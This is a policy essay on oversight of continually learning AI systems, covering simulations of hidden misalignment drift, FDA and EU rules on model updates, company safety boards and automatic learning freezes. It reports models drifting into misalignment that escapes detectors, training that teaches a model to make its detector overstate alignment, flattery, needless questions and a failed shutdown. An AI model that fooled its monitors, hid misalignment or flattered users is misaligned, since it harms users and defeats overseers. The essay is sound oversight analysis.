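Suppose each nightly update to the imaginary assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a harmful habit that the monitor can't detect. The operator rolls back the habits it can detect, but the hidden ones stay. After a year, there is a 31% chance that the assistant has at least one hidden habit, even though the alarm record would look no worse than before.

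This calculation assumes that hidden habits never disappear, which Clymer and colleagues question in an objection to their own argument. They argue that random changes should disturb alignment because it is a very specific state, but misalignment that stays hidden from every detector is also a very specific state, so random changes should disturb it too. For drift to run mainly from alignment to covert misalignment, there would have to be far more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and training would have to be able to make that move without a loss of performance. Clymer and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested these claims.

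The paper also describes two simple simulations. In the first, each of 10,000 AI agents had its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step. The program removed the misaligned agents it could detect and replaced them with aligned ones that inherited traits from the current population. Agents that drifted quickly were soon removed, so alignment declined more slowly over time. The population lost about as much alignment between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. When fewer agents were slow to drift at the start, misalignment had more time to build up. This protection depends on having a population to choose from, so an operator that runs one shared model and replaces it every night would have no slower-drifting agents to keep.

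The second simulation trained a model consisting of four numbers, which represented its capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a misalignment detector. The reward included the detector's reading. Training raised the reading partly by making the detector overstate the model's alignment, after which small random pushes towards misalignment could accumulate undetected. When Clymer and colleagues penalized distortion of the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. Operators should therefore prefer detectors that a model can't fool without getting worse at its work, if they can find any.

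Their experiment with real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on neutral instructions and then asked whether it would break the law to protect itself or gain power, but its answers changed little. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit steady drift. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly reasoned in a benign way. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or unimportant in practice.

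One reader objected that damaging a model's safety training would probably return the model to its behavior before that training, which might be bad but would not be a hidden plan. This distinction matters for predicting catastrophes, but less for an operator counting harmful answers, who has to stop the learning in either case.

Better measurements could settle some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. An operator could use it to check whether its own updates favor a harmful trait, without relying on an analogy with heat.

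### Whether a frozen system is safer

These experiments all concern the dangers of changing a model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a fixed system also becomes unsafe, because the world around it keeps changing.

Behdin and colleagues describe four kinds of change. A system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when recommendations change what people like. Conditions change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or wear in a robot's joints. Goals can change when regulators or owners set new requirements. And situations arise that no training covered, including rare disasters that the system treats as impossible. A fixed system handles these worse over time until people notice and retrain it. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning can stop where a perfect solution is achievable, as in checkers, but they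 think few real deployments are like that.

Their best evidence comes from Lyft, a ride-hailing company that in 2021 began using an algorithm that learned continually how to match drivers with passengers. It enabled drivers to complete millions more rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in additional annual revenue. Lyft first checked the algorithm with switchback experiments, which alternate between two systems over time. An ordinary holdout, which runs both systems at once on separate groups of passengers, would have worked badly because the groups would have competed for the same drivers. The results show that continual learning can increase rides and revenue, but they don't measure safety.

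Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a feedback signal that their operators can trust. They count clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, but these signals are much less reliable as measures of harm than of use or revenue, as the rewards behind Composer's needless questions and GPT-4o's flattery showed. The condition is harder to meet than the paper suggests, especially for assistants whose users can enjoy responses that harm them. The paper does recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback system for when the learning system misbehaves.

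The safer course depends on how fast a frozen system gets worse and how often learning goes wrong. Suppose the imaginary assistant's harm rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points a month without updates.

| Policy | Additional harms in a year |
|---|---|
| Freeze for the whole year | About 2.2 million |
| Retrain every three months, returning to 1% each time | About 550,000 |
| Learn every night, holding the rate at 1% apart from bad updates | About 60,000 for each bad update that doubles the rate |

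The last row assumes that the operator takes six days to detect a bad update and then removes it at once. With these figures, nightly learning is better than quarterly retraining if it produces fewer than about nine bad updates a year, and better than a year-long freeze if it produces fewer than about 36. If the frozen system got worse a tenth as fast, one bad update a year would make nightly learning slightly worse than quarterly retraining.

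An operator can directly measure how fast a frozen system deteriorates with real users by keeping a holdout group on the reference version and tracking the results each month. Those results also show how long a freeze can last before it does more harm than the learning it stopped.

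## Rules and institutions: who can order an AI system to stop learning

Someone must have the authority to order a freeze, and someone must decide when it ends. In every commercial case above, the company that built the system made both decisions. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can also stop some AI systems, but their rules on learning mostly cover which changes a company may make without asking them first.

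### Changes approved in advance

FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. It reviews a device as it exists at that moment, and the manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer make changes it has already described to FDA without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA issued final recommendations for AI devices in December 2024 and a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

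A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance each should reach. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August edition also describes when a change still requires a new application.

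Under the December 2024 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. The comparison with the original guards against bio-creep, the slow decline that can occur when each version only has to match its predecessor.

If a version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause outside the plan. Retesting is fair when a server crashed during the test, but it can also give a bad update another chance to pass. An unacceptable update with a 5% chance of passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

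FDA accepts plans for automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but warns that they are more complex to review. The manufacturer must state how often updates will happen and whether every device will receive the same ones. FDA suggests "boundaries or guardrails" to limit the extent of automatic updates. FDA scientist Nicholas Petrick confirmed at a webinar recorded in the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025) that the recommendations cover continuously learning devices, and he urged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

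On monitoring, the December edition mostly lists questions for the manufacturer to consider: how it will track adverse events for each update, how it will notice a decline in one group of patients, what it will do if a new version causes more adverse events than earlier ones, and whether it will have criteria or a plan for a rollback, "if applicable". These are good questions, but a manufacturer can answer them without naming a harm rate at which learning must stop.

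The recommendations are not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and FDA can ask a court to seize the product or forbid its sale. FDA's power is therefore clearest when a device learns in a way the plan didn't allow. It is less clear when a device follows its plan and still causes harm, unless the manufacturer wrote a stopping rule into the plan.

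### An intensive-care monitor

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

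In one version of the story, the retrained software meets both conditions, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases the change without a new application. In another, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

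The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points, for example, no version's sensitivity may fall below 88%.

The margin also limits how fast the device can learn. If the retrained software is exactly as sensitive as the original, the manufacturer would need about 1,900 real emergencies to have a 90% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that it is within the margin. A group of hospitals that records 20 a day would take more than three months to collect them. This plan would allow a few updates a year, but nightly learning would need a much larger network of hospitals or a looser margin.

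In another example, the manufacturer of a ventilator program has to change the reference standard, the method that determines the right answer in each case. FDA would require a new application even though the plan allowed the retraining. The rule is sensible because a new standard can make an update look better or worse without any change in the software.

### How many devices keep learning

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted the plans among AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan. Only 72% of those 43 publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way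 to notify users.

These figures don't show how many devices learn continuously, because a plan may only allow engineers to retrain a device occasionally. But a device with no plan needs a new application before it can make significant changes to itself. At most 43 of the devices from those three years are therefore allowed to make such changes without one, and the number is probably close to 0. FDA's product category for much radiology software, the largest field for medical AI, excludes adaptive algorithms.

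By June 2026, FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI devices, apparently none of which used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The plans are a reasonable model for regulating learning systems, but they have had little practical testing on systems that learn continuously.

Even devices that don't learn can fail soon after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices. According to the American Hospital Association's summary, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of them had 182 recall events in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Review before sale evidently misses some faults that appear in use, and each automatic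 update would create another chance to miss one.

The FDA may need new legal authority to monitor AI devices after they are sold. Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it does, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people think the FDA's existing powers are enough.

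### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rules on continued learning cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. The Act defines these loops as biased outputs that influence the system's future inputs. For example, a lending system that rejects everyone from one district collects no data on which of them would have repaid, so it can't use its own records to correct the mistake.

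Article 43 of the Act requires a provider, the company responsible for a system, to have the system assessed again after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it is unplanned and affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. As with FDA's plans, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count, even if the system makes them by itself.

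FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving the device, but under the EU Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess their own compliance. Such a provider could approve its own vague plan, and perhaps nobody outside the company would read it until something went wrong. Medical software in Europe must also satisfy separate device laws, which have no direct equivalent of FDA's plans.

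After sale, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A provider that has reason to think the system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The people who oversee the system must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button halts the whole system, and the Act doesn't require a switch that halts only learning.

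Outside intervention is slower. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. National authorities can then order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and can allow up to 15 working days for this. A system that updates every five hours would go through 72 versions during the 15-day reporting period.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

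The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are further along. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission could use these powers against a chatbot that became dangerous through learning. Each step involves a formal procedure, so the powers are better suited to a lasting problem than to one caused by an update the night before.

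Wilf-Townsend sees a deeper problem with rules that choose which models to regulate based on the computing power used to train them, as parts of the EU Act do. A model below the limit at release could gain dangerous abilities later. Continued learning can also mean that the person who changes a model isn't the one with the expertise to foresee the risks. In his example, an insurance agent uses a specialized tool that gradually learns from the agent's work to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change unintentionally, but the developer understands such risks far better.

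Under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, but it is unclear whether ordinary use of a learning tool counts as modifying it. It would be more practical to hold the company that designed the learning process responsible, since it can limit what the tool learns and the agent using it can't.

### Safety committees and hired auditors

AI companies have also created their own oversight bodies. The closest to a trial's data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is probably OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September, Altman left the committee and the company made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases,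 and it receives monitoring reports afterwards. It can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. In 2025, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee could halt a release.

This is more formal power than a DSMB has, but the committee depends on what the company measures and reports. The committee already existed when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing it for flattery. A committee that reviews major releases would also have trouble with a system that updates every night, because each update may seem minor.

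Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to go ahead with a model. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect some of the company's directors. Electing directors can influence the company's priorities over years, but it is far too slow to stop a bad update.

A company can also ignore its advisers. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools. It had not consulted its ethics board about the announcement, and nine of the members, who had no other way to stop the company, resigned.

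Outside auditors are the newest addition. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so they may choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

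| Body | Independence | Data it sees | Speed | Power to stop | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSMB | Outside experts, usually paid by the sponsor | Results for each treatment group | Planned meetings, with urgent calls when needed | Recommends | Charter agreed before enrollment |
| FDA | Government agency | The manufacturer's application and adverse event reports | Usually slow | Can seek a court order | The approved change plan |
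| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Government body | Can demand access to a model | Formal procedure | Can restrict a model's sale and fine its provider | The AI Act |
| OpenAI's committee | Directors who are not executives | Company briefings and reports | Before major releases | Can delay or halt a release | A mandate to review releases |
| Auditors under the accord | Outsiders hired by the company | Depends on their contract | Depends on their contract | Depends on their contract | Standards due January 31, 2027 |

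The auditors are unlikely to catch a bad update as it happens, but they could test whether the shutdown mechanisms work. On September 20, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm in time, but the automatic shutdown failed. Auditors might find such a fault before a real emergency by triggering unannounced practice alarms every few months.

### Reporting harm after release

A company can report only the harms it knows about, so regulators in medicine and transport also collect reports from professionals and the public. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose adverse event reporting for AI. They argue that many risks depend on how people use a system and appear only after release. Regulators also know much less than the companies do, and reports would help close that gap. Agencies such as the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unsafe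 products, including AI, but they need to know which ones are dangerous.

Designers of a reporting system have to decide which events must be reported, what information to include, who reports and how quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports only for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. If the duty to report is too broad or vague, companies may avoid taking part or send the agency too many poor reports. The agency also needs staff to read the reports it receives. The US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024.

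User reports could reveal a rise in harm quickly. If users report one in every 1,000 of the imaginary assistant's harms, its operator receives about 10 reports a day at the accepted 1% harm rate and 20 a day at 2%. An alarm that goes off at 16 or more reports in a day would have a false alarm rate just under 5% and would detect the doubling 84% of the time. Reviewers who grade 100 random interactions a day would need ten days to do as well, because reports come from all 1,000,000 daily interactions.

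Nobody knows what fraction of harms users report. A news story about the assistant could double the number of reports in a day without any change in harm, and users may not report harms that they enjoy or don't recognize. So although reports are a good reason to grade more cases quickly, they don't give a reliable estimate of the harm rate.

For a system that keeps learning, each report should also record the version and the time so that investigators can tell which update was responsible. Gailmard and colleagues count near misses as reportable events, and regulators could count automatic freezes and rollbacks as near misses. Successful halts, which companies now have little reason to announce, would then become public.

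### A monitoring board for a learning system

Calls for review boards at AI companies have usually been for ethics boards that advise directors or review planned releases, or for institutional review boards, which in medicine approve a study's methods before it starts. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) instead does its main work after the study starts. A DSMB for AI would give independent experts the harm data from a deployed system and a say in whether it keeps learning.

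The most obvious objection is that a board that meets quarterly would act too slowly. In the three months between meetings, the imaginary assistant would go through 91 versions, and a system that updates every five hours would go through more than 400. If an update doubled the assistant's harm rate the day after a meeting, it would cause about 900,000 harms beyond the accepted level before the next meeting. A board can hold urgent calls, as the CAST board did, but someone or something has to alert it.

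The firewall that hides a trial's results from the people running it would not work for an AI system, because the operator usually sees users' conversations already and online learning requires them. The board could instead keep a set of test questions and a monitor secret from the developers. The board's results would then remain useful even if training had taught the system to satisfy the company's own monitor.

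Access to conversations also raises a privacy problem. Trial participants agree to let others examine their results, but most chatbot users have not agreed to let a board read their conversations. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous, individual monitoring could seriously intrude on privacy. Board members could work mainly from counts and from conversations with names removed, which would protect users better but might hide harms that can only be recognized from the missing details.

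The hardest objection is that an assistant may flatter, mislead or encourage dependence in ways that nobody defined or measured beforehand, so the board would have no count of these harms. But outsiders can ask for a missing measurement. The CAST board, for example, insisted on a boundary for harm when the investigators had planned to test only for benefit. If OpenAI's expert testers had been able to take their doubts about GPT-4o to an independent board, it could have asked for a test of flattery before the release.

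There are also far too many AI products for each to have a board, and a system that learns separately for every user would give its board too much to review. A board makes sense for a system with shared weights and many users, especially if its mistakes can injure people, but makes little sense for a program that recommends films.

### Automatic freezes and independent restarts

Speed is a manageable problem if the board doesn't have to order the first halt. A statistical rule can freeze learning at any hour, and the board can then take a few days to decide whether it should resume. A freeze has to be quick and is easy to reverse, so a fairly crude rule will do. Before learning resumes, somebody has to work out whether the system, its users or the grader changed, and whether the engineers' repair deals with the cause. The company also has more to gain from a restart than the people who may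 suffer from it.

In the simplest version, every alarm goes to the board. With the CUSUM set at 20, the assistant would have a false alarm about every two months, which may be too many urgent meetings for part-time members. An intermediate test would reduce them. After an alarm, learning freezes, and extra reviewers grade 1,000 new interactions with the frozen version within a day. The charter fixes what happens next:

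| Harms in 1,000 new cases | Action | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Learning resumes | 58% | 1% |
| 11 to 15 | Learning stays frozen until the board decides | 37% | 14% |
| 16 or more | Rollback, and learning stays frozen until the board decides | 5% | 85% |

The board would then hear about only two or three false alarms a year, but would almost always hear about a real doubling of harm. Detection takes about six days, grading takes one day, and a rollback takes one more. If all goes well, an update that doubles harm would cause about 80,000 additional harms, compared with 900,000 if a quarterly board acted alone. Most of the remaining harm comes from slow detection, which no board can fix.

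The board shouldn't take too long, because a frozen system may get worse. If the harm rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, as assumed earlier, a month's freeze would add about 15,000 harms. That is far fewer than the 300,000 from a month at a 2% harm rate, but enough to justify a deadline. If the board misses the deadline, learning should stay frozen. Otherwise, a company that wanted to restart learning would benefit from delay. The charter should also let engineers fix security holes during a freeze, after testing each fix separately.

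When a single confirmed case, such as a death, triggers the freeze, the board should meet within a day or two and be able to recommend a rollback or a withdrawal.

The arrangement still depends on the company obeying the board, and it offers no protection if the company can rewrite the charter after an alarm. Regulators could make the board harder to ignore without running it themselves. The FDA could approve the freezing rule and the board's role as part of a change control plan. A manufacturer that restarted learning without the board's permission would then be departing from its plan. In Europe, a provider could include the same rules in the changes it documents at the first assessment. A chatbot company not covered by these regimes would have to bind itself by contract, and an outside auditor could check that the switch works and that only the board can turn learning back on.
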